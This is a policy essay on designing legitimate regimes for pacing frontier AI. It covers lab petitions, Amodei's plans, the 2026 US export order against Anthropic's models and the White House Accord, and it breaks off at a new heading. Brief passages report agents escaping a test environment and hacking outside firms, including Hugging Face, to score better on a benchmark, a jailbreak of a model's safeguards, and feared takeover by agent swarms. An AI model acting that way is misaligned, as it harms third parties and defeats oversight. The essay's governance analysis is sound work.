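# Designing a legitimate regime for pacing frontier AI: who decides, on what thresholds, with what appeal and for how long

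## What pacing means and what would make it legitimate

Pacing means deliberately setting how fast companies develop or release more capable AI, rather than halting that work altogether. A pacing regime is the set of rules and bodies that decide when development or release of the most advanced AI must slow down, must wait or may proceed. The idea moved to the centre of AI policy during 2026, after staff and executives of the largest AI laboratories asked the US government to prepare for it. Much of the argument since then has been about whether pacing would work. Whether it would be legitimate is a separate question. A pacing regime is legitimate if those subject to it, including those who lose by its decisions, have good reason to accept it.

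A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, first on an enormous body of data (pre-training) and then on narrower tasks. This takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, measured in individual operations (FLOP). The same chips can train the next model, run experiments for it, or serve the current one to users (inference). In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) points out that frontier work needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives anyone trying to restrain it some leverage. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor than compute, and they increase what can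 be done with any compute that escapes control.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces its more capable successors. In *AI*, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) describes three stages. First, people do the research with AI's help. Then AI does most of it under supervision. Finally, AI designs, trains and tests its successor without human involvement. Parekh uses the term only for the last stage and says the industry is in the second.

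Researchers disagree about how much AI already speeds up its own development. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence in August 2026 and found that the length of software task a model can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. There was less evidence about "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's benchmarks showed capabilities rising more steeply, while the independent group Epoch AI saw no speed-up. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is therefore stronger than it was in the summer, though METR's finding concerns a single company.

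### From a petition to draft legislation

In 2023, Elon Musk and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, among others, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on frontier AI development (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*), but no major developer paused.

The 2026 proposal grew out of the laboratories' own disclosures, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* recounts. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. On 4 June the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a closed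 test environment. They had then broken into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score better on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Their one request was that the US government back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They want to be able to slow automated AI development, so their target is recursive self-improvement, not AI in general. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By 4 August there were more than 1,300 signatories, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier”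 Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), in which the congressman backed the statement and asked for mandatory rules.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a tally that divides early signatures of the statement by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. It gives 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The combined share is small, about 4%, although Mowshowitz notes that the best-known researchers signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his firm had helped shape its language. The statement is therefore partly a request from the firms that a pacing regime would regulate, and some critics have accused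 the laboratories of wanting protection from rivals.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz credits much of the support to this restraint, because people could sign even if they thought a slowdown was premature or had not made up their minds about the dangers. But the signatories left open the hard question of who would use the tools once they exist. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, came closest to answering it in a separate comment. He wanted democratic processes to set the pace, and added that the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without the information they need.

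On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for the industry to slow the growth of capabilities now. He did so because AI's part in building the next generation of AI had sharply accelerated progress since the summer, and because of the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. In 2023 he had thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

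His plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the laboratory with access like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law would otherwise obstruct them. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within two days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

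On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for legislation with five principles, which Parekh summarises. Developers would have to assess risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and disclose serious incidents. Government or licensed third parties would test models and could block both releases and internal training. The law would require embedded evaluators. Developers would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help improve the next one. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up. The second and fifth principles would create powers to stop a company from proceeding, which the July signatories had not mentioned.

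### Pausing, pacing and staging release

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and safe development is possible. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) objects that a country that halts progress may have to resume it later from a worse position. Leicht uses "pacing" to mean choosing the speed of development, going faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions.

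Pacing and pausing overlap in mechanism. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level come into existence within a jurisdiction, and it lists a temporary pause as the first of its four options. One of its rules would require companies to devote a minimum share of their compute to serving outside customers, and this rule would become a pause if the minimum were set at 100%.

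What really separates them is the restart. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which simply halts further progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. He expects green-lighting to be the harder of the two to build internationally, since it may require countries to share algorithms and other secrets, and he worries that it would centralise AI development. A pause can begin with one order that treats everyone alike. A pacing regime has to say both stop and go, again and again, often about particular models. Pacing is the milder policy, then, but it asks more of whoever administers it. (A pause postpones this problem without removing it, because somebody eventually has to decide that the pause is over.)

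Slowing development is also different from staging release. Anthropic's voluntary measures of November, as Parekh lists them, include both. Two of them slow development. The company put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable. Another measure stages release by pausing the general release of new frontier models until the company's safeguards against misuse improve.

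Staging release makes sense against misuse by outsiders, but it does little about recursive self-improvement, because a company that withholds a model from the public can keep using it internally. It may even widen the gap between a company's AI and everyone else's, which the Institute for Progress lists among the risks of automated research because it concentrates power. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring models to reach a minimum age before they may assist AI research. This would have the opposite effect, because the public would probably get a new model before the developer's researchers could use it to build the next one. The US government's mid-2026 restrictions on particular models were mainly a form of staging, since they limited who could access finished systems.

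### Input limits, safety gates and speed limits

Leicht complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He sorts the possibilities into three kinds and thinks a durable regime would combine them in sequence.

Input limits restrict the resources that go into making AI better, above all compute. Leicht says they are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, and because a company that moves chips from research to serving customers can still earn money. They are also fairly easy to game. For example, the AI Futures Project says a developer under such a limit could have an outside firm generate training data with the developer's own model, count the work as serving a customer, and take the data back.

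Safety gates are standards that a developer must clear before going further, such as Amodei's testing requirement and capability thresholds. A gate targets danger more directly than a compute limit does, but someone has to judge how dangerous a model is. The AI Futures Project considers a cap on assessed risk the ideal form of regulation if government executes it well, but warns that companies will press the assessors to find their systems safe. It also considers such a cap more exposed to "government malice" than a compute rule. An official who dislikes one company could interfere with its risk assessment, whereas a compute rule applies equally to every frontier company.

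Speed limits, such as Amodei's waiting period, cap how much progress is allowed in a given time. Leicht regards them as a practical way to ban the most extreme kind of recursive self-improvement without first having to prove that it is possible. The AI Futures Project makes a similar point about its minimum-age rule, which would be most restrictive if AI research took off quickly and a comparatively small burden if it did not. People who doubt that such a takeoff will happen therefore have less reason to oppose the rule.

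Leicht also insists that pacing differs from safety legislation, since a government could slow the frontier without imposing substantive safety requirements. That holds for input limits and speed limits, but it is hard to reconcile with safety gates, which are safety requirements by his own definition. This matters for the design of a regime because the instruments that track danger most closely also leave the most to the judgement of officials and assessors. Published proposals have tended to give little detail on how those judgements would be made. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposed framework for governing frontier AI specified the displacement of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, the methods of measurement or the institutions that would assess the models.

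### Whether to pace at all

Opponents of pacing first point to the harm that delay would do. Amodei himself gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The Institute for Progress cites new medicines and faster growth as reasons not to take any slowdown lightly. A lot of money is also at stake. Axios reports that about 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in September that developers should "run as fast as you can", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

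The objection with the most weight in Washington is that China won't pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in early September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't, and that nothing else would matter if they pulled ahead (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American laboratories would slow Chinese ones as well, since they would have weaker models to copy and weaker algorithms to steal. This seems right, but Amodei, in Parekh's summary, puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months, which limits how much the United States could slow down alone.

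Carlsmith, who favours having the option of restraint, adds that a badly designed effort could make things worse. It could concentrate power, let authoritarian governments gain ground or provoke a backlash. It could also create an "overhang", a stock of unused progress that arrives all at once when the restraint ends.

Other critics think pacing is far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the July statement soft-pedalling, in comments that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that ordinary security measures could contain a system that was improving itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's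 standard of care "woefully inadequate". Anthropic's 14-day wait, much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, lends this some support. The AI Futures Project, which wants pacing, gives an illustrative estimate that a well-run risk assessment regime would lower the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to around 40%. Anyone who believes those figures could reasonably ask why development should continue at all.

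Much of this disagreement is about how large the danger is, which no available measurement can settle. The Institute for Progress proposes a way to act despite that uncertainty. Policymakers would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A developer that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move people and compute into safety work or into spreading existing AI more widely. Sceptics can accept such a rule because they expect it never to apply. Someone would still have to write the rule and certify that a developer had crossed a threshold.

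### Why effectiveness is not enough

Even if a pacing regime worked, and laboratories used the extra time to make their systems safer, it would still order one company to wait while a rival carried on, and it would delay treatments that some people need. Each time it allowed a model to proceed, it would expose many people to a risk they had no part in choosing.

Good results are one reason to accept decisions like these, but the results of pacing are unusually hard to see. If a slowdown prevents a disaster, nobody can prove that the disaster would otherwise have happened. Developers are also in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would be safer if all slowed down but loses by slowing alone. A company will hold back only if it trusts the regime to hold its rivals back too. A company that sees the regime as a tool of its competitors or of a hostile administration has a strong reason to hide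 its compute or lobby for exemptions.

Political theorists have worked on a similar problem in the European Union, which makes binding decisions at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from people's participation in choosing their government and its policies, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy for the process between the two, which depends on how competently, openly and accountably officials reach decisions, and whom they consult. Schmidt argued that input and output can partly make up for each other, since voters may tolerate a remote institution that performs well or forgive poor results from a government they chose. Good throughput does not make up for a bad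 policy, but a secretive or corrupt process can discredit even a good policy or an elected government.

Central banks show that an institution can earn much of its legitimacy from its results, with little direct public participation. But anyone can check the inflation figures every month, and a pacing body would have no comparable number. Its legitimacy would have to depend more on who authorised it and how it makes decisions.

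In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane examined bodies that operate across borders, as a mature pacing regime would have to. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means that an institution is justified in making rules and that those subject to them have moral reasons to comply even with rules they dislike. To meet their standard, an institution needs the continuing consent of democratic states. It must respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly improve on, and act consistently with its professed procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders the information to judge whether it does these things, and allow them to challenge its aims and terms of accountability. Buchanan and Keohane don't accept state consent alone as sufficient, because many states do not represent their people,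 and they don't require full global democracy, because nobody can currently provide it.

None of these authors was writing about AI, and their criteria do not translate into a statute clause by clause. Applied to a power to slow or stop frontier models, they support five tests:

1. Authorised decision-makers. Elected representatives, or states through an agreement, have said who may order a stop and who may lift one. A regime fails if officials stretch a power that legislators granted for another purpose, or if companies settle the matter among themselves.
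2. Published grounds. The decision-maker states the threshold and the reasons in a form that people outside government and the laboratories can examine and dispute. Where security requires some secrecy, someone independent has to see what the public cannot.
3. A way to contest. An affected party can take the decision to a person or body that did not make it and that has the power to reverse it. This has to cover decisions to let a model proceed as well as decisions to stop one.
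4. An end date. Orders, and the powers behind them, lapse unless someone renews them for stated reasons.
5. A voice for those affected. Smaller developers, independent scientists and the public can influence the rules before they bind, as can people in countries that host no frontier developer.

The fourth test is the least explicit in the theory. It follows from Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that an institution do at least as well as the feasible alternatives, because whether an institution meets that requirement can change over time. A new generation of models appears every few months, so a restriction that was justified when it was adopted may lose its justification within months.

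Meeting all five tests takes time, and AI's speed is the reason for pacing it. Leicht observes that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models. A regime that had to finish a hearing before acting might well act too late, but the tests don't require the hearing to come first. Governments commonly let officials act immediately in an emergency and require them to justify the decision soon afterwards, and a stop order could work the same way. The realistic comparison for a proposed regime, on Leicht's account, is with what politicians would do if they became frightened before anyone had designed something better: close a laboratory or two, ban new deployments, or summon the chief executives and tell them that recursive self-improvement is now forbidden.

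## Release control without published rules: the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third, before officials had finished writing the procedure for such cases. Both actions did more to stage the release of models than to slow their development, but they show how a government behaves when it can stop particular models and nobody has settled beforehand who decides, on what grounds or for how long.

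### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before their release. On 21 May he had put off signing a similar order because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The signed order cut the government's review period from 90 days in the unsigned draft to 30, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

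*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave a group of agencies 60 days for two tasks. One was to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model would become a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets that threshold after consulting other officials. The other task was to work with developers to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

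The 30-day limit applies only to how long the government may have a model before the developer passes it to the trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the model may then stay with those partners before the public can use it, and OpenAI's next model stalled at that stage.

On paper, a developer could refuse to take part. Under one clause, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order leaves departments' powers under other laws intact and creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer that joined the review would have had no recourse under the order if officials dragged it out. The order has no expiry date. It also does not cover recursive self-improvement, since the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities and the review concerns only release.

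*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order was a sound framework for a regulatory regime and that its main fault was that Trump had not made it mandatory. A separate legal analysis in Just Security concluded that he could not lawfully have done so alone. A mandatory regime would have needed an existing statute, which the order did not invoke, or a new one from Congress. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department turned to existing export law.

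### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with safeguards against misuse for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order covering both models at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June.

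Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in a signed letter that Anthropic would need a licence "until further notice" before giving any foreign person access (News Times 2026, quoting Bloomberg's report). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans.

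Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs an export licence for a particular item. He did not have to write a general rule, and the public could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. Members of Congress said in a letter of 18 June that they had to work out the legal basis from press accounts and conversations with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the extension of export controls to AI models and to access to them as unprecedented.

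Lutnick cited laws that let the government control civilian technology which an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain why these two models needed controls. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to having the model read one codebase and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. However, it said officials had offered only verbal evidence, and the Commerce Department declined to comment to Bloomberg, so outsiders had no government account to compare with the company's.

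Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a fuller explanation that an official gave Axios. The official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model now had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This is a serious reason, given what Anthropic had disclosed in April about the hacking abilities of an earlier Mythos model, but it is different from the jailbreak. A restriction imposed because of the jailbreak should have ended when Anthropic fixed it, whereas nothing Anthropic did to Fable 5 could have shortened the wait for the government to secure its own systems.

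Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Officials who believe that hundreds of millions of people already have access to a dangerous model have good reason to skip consultation, but they could still have published their reasons for the decision the following week.

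Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court, though a judge might not review such an order. It complied, negotiated and publicly objected to both the decision and how it was made. The company said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts". It also warned that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

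Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he sent a letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named entities without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter said talks had "yielded significant progress" and suitable safeguards were now in place. It also said, without elaborating, that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. The commitment on releases could mean anything from notifying the government to asking its permission. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department removed the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July, as it had announced in a statement reported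 in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. The order had lasted 18 days.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day of the partial reprieve for Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. The company said the government had asked for this after seeing the models' capabilities. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reports both statements. It also notes that on 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad one.

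Much less is on record about this decision than about the order to Anthropic. OpenAI attributed the request to "the U.S. government" without naming an official or a department, and its announcement gave no security finding and no end date. Accounts also differ on how much control the government had over the partners. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating, while the risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) wrote that the government had vetted them. The difference matters because vetting, unlike being informed, gives officials a say in which companies get the best tools first.

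OpenAI was formally free to refuse. It said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. In one respect it was in a worse position than Anthropic, which had a signed letter citing a law and could dispute it. A company that agrees to an informal request has no decision to appeal and no stated condition to satisfy.

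### The framework of August

The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, the end of the 60 days Trump had given the agencies, but it has described the document only in general terms. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, officials have not disclosed the framework's contents, its legal basis or the companies taking part. Protect Democracy requested this information under the Freedom of Information Act in August, then sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices for it on 1 September. Several senators wrote to the administration with similar questions.

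The administration had not yet published the framework when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He was still asking which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Trump's executive order requires a classified benchmark, but its clause on the wider framework does not call for classification. Because the framework has been kept secret anyway, a developer outside the talks cannot know whether its next model is covered, how long a review might last or what would happen if it declined. Outsiders also cannot tell which of the models released since August went through the process.

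### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists internal monitoring as a fourth layer and says the agreement leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White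 House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the White House published a set of dates that evening. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", in the White House's words (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*,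 The Jerusalem Post). That is a sensible priority after the Hugging Face incident.

These dates make the Accord easier to check, but the pledges remain voluntary. Each company hires its own auditor, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December commitments don't give anyone the power to stop a model, and they don't address the August framework. The government therefore has a public agreement about how companies supervise themselves and a separate, secret arrangement about what they may release.

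### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare analysis and the Center for American Progress article, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. He accepts that no single step created it, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, without explicit authority from Congress. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but it did so two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

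Writers with different politics reached the same view earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, says its author predicted a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" when Trump signed the order. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the delay to GPT-5.6 that Anthropic was not a special case. Transformer accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called this the worst version of a licensing regime because officials had acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

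"Licensing" describes Anthropic's case almost literally, since Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement. Applying the word to OpenAI requires an inference about why the company agreed. OpenAI's statements show reluctance but don't mention any threat. Still, a developer has to plan around what officials might do, and after 12 June any developer that received a request knew that the last company reported to have turned one down had lost its two best models from the market. "Licensing" therefore seems a fair word for the practice in June and July. It is harder to judge whether the word still fits in December, because that depends on how officials are using a framework that nobody outside can read.

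Conner goes too far in calling the June export order a stark contradiction of Trump's promise not to create a licensing requirement. Legally it probably wasn't, because Trump's disclaimer applies only to the section of his order on frontier models, and that order preserves powers that departments already had. Developers could still reasonably have taken the disclaimer as a promise, and the export order came ten days later.

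The administration's case deserves some weight. The models could find serious flaws in software that governments and hospitals use, and Congress had not passed a law designed to deal with them. Waiting for one would have left the models available for months. The restrictions were also short. A voluntary framework is quicker to set up and revise than a statute, and White House spokeswoman Liz Huston, quoted by IAPP, described the June order as "a common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". Even Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

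These points justify a fast decision, and perhaps a temporary one without a hearing, but they are a much weaker justification for what came later. By August the emergency had passed, both companies had their models back on the market, and officials had had two months to write rules they could publish. In June, Axios's *AI+ Government* newsletter had described the approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules, and that description still fit after the August framework.

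### An earlier quarrel with Anthropic

The June order also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, which in effect barred defence contractors from using its technology, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. The two sides were still in litigation in two federal courts when Anthropic revealed the abilities of Mythos in April.

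The known facts fit more than one explanation of why Lutnick acted. Some evidence supports a security motive. Officials reportedly asked for a pause first, they soon held back an OpenAI model as well, and they lifted the controls within three weeks. But Anthropic says that rival models with the same ability stayed on sale, and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter for treating Fable 5 differently. Anthropic also received an order where OpenAI received a request, though that may only be because Anthropic had already refused a request. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

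A published threshold would have removed much of this doubt, because anyone with access to the models could have checked whether Fable 5 crossed it and GPT-5.5 did not. Without one, officials have no way to show that they acted in good faith, and bad faith would be hard to detect. Conner gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. He objects that the present arrangement would allow this to happen in secret, though he does not allege that it has happened.

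### The episode against the five tests

The first score is the hardest to give. Congress authorised export controls, and keeping a hacking tool from foreign adversaries falls within their purpose. But Transformer argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone, and used export law knowing that Anthropic would have to withdraw the model completely. If so, officials used the power for a purpose other than the one Congress granted it for. The Harvard Law Review essay also notes that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. The table scores the release controls separately from the Accord because the Accord is more open but contains no power to stop anything.

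| Test | Release controls, June to August | White House Accord, September to December |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised decision-makers | Doubtful. Export law gave Lutnick some authority. Officials have cited no statute for the August framework, and OpenAI named none behind the request it received. | Partly met. An elected president signed it, but Congress passed no law and nobody gained authority to order a stop. |
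| Published grounds | Not met. The threshold is classified, the framework is secret and the letter of 12 June gave no specific reasons. | Partly met. The commitments and dates are public, but the minimum standards are not due until 31 January 2027. |
| A way to contest | Not met in practice. Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order, and OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge. | Not met. The December commitments include no route for outsiders to challenge a company's compliance. |
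| An end date | Not met. Anthropic's order ran "until further notice" and OpenAI announced no end date. Both restrictions ended quickly, but at officials' discretion. | Not met. The December dates are for starting work, and none of them requires a renewal. |
| A voice for those affected | Not met. Legislators and a nonprofit had to ask for basic information afterwards. | Not met. The signatories were the president and six large companies. |

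## Decision rights: who can order a slowdown and who can refuse one

In June the Commerce Department judged how dangerous Fable 5 was, forced Anthropic to withdraw it, and decided 18 days later that the company could offer it freely again. The department was exercising several decision rights at once. A decision right is the recognised authority of a named person or body to make, block or reverse a particular decision. Proposals for pacing often combine these rights too, under a word like "oversight", which can mean at least four separate rights.

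The right to measure includes access to a model and its records, and a say over which tests to run. The right to recommend allows its holder to advise the decision-maker on what to do. The right to stop is the power to issue a stop order, which is binding and suspends or restricts a model's development, internal use or release. The right to let work resume is the power to lift that order because the developer has fixed the problem or because the remaining risk seems worth taking.

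Anyone free to ignore a recommendation to slow down has, in practice, the right to refuse. Even with full access, an embedded evaluator cannot slow anything if the chief executive disagrees. The right to let work resume gets the least attention but gives its holder a lot of leverage. Anthropic, for example, made its vague commitment to work with the government on "releases" while its best models were off the market and it was badly placed to argue over the wording.

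### Control as the power to say no

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask who controls the speed of AI development, rather than how fast is too fast. They define control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action in time to change the outcome. Whoever has this capacity must also answer for failing to use it. Warning, auditing and publishing do not amount to control under this definition, and neither does an off switch unless somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it.

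The paper puts three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems:

1. Which people within the organisation have the power to refuse, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what powers do they have if they object?
3. What follows once AI is producing new AI too quickly for people to check?

An acceptable answer names a decision owner, a person with defined authority whom others can question afterwards. It gives the date the arrangement took effect and a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It also describes a stop procedure that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or says that nobody has done so.

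The most useful part of the proposal is that it makes a named person responsible for the decision. If a committee approves a model, each member can later say that the others were satisfied. But the paper concedes that too much personal exposure pushes people towards whichever decision is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. It would therefore judge the decision's owner on whether he disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings in writing, not on the outcome. Pacing decisions almost have to be judged this way, since nobody can prove afterwards that a stop was needed.

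To show that none of this is new, Rosenbacke and colleagues match fifty older mechanisms to their questions. Fourteen concern who inside an organisation can refuse, thirteen concern outside checks, ten concern whether checking keeps up, and five concern publicity. The other eight bear on the whole argument. They conclude that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest, so for now they ask laboratories only to publish their answers, and leave contracts and statutes for later.

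This is weak evidence that a small start will grow into an adequate regime. The authors say they chose the examples as illustrations and that the examples do not show that arrangements from other sectors would work for AI. A list of famous mechanisms also leaves out the single rules that led nowhere. (Three of the authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

The list is more useful as a source of designs, because several entries separate rights that AI proposals tend to combine. Rome's tribunes could block the government's actions but could not govern. Sweden's Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges, can only recommend, but it does so in public before parliament votes. In a launch control room, any one station can hold the countdown. The paper covers how work restarts in much less detail. It leaves the length of a stop and who may extend it to a later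 rulebook, though it suggests a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

### Laboratories and their own stops
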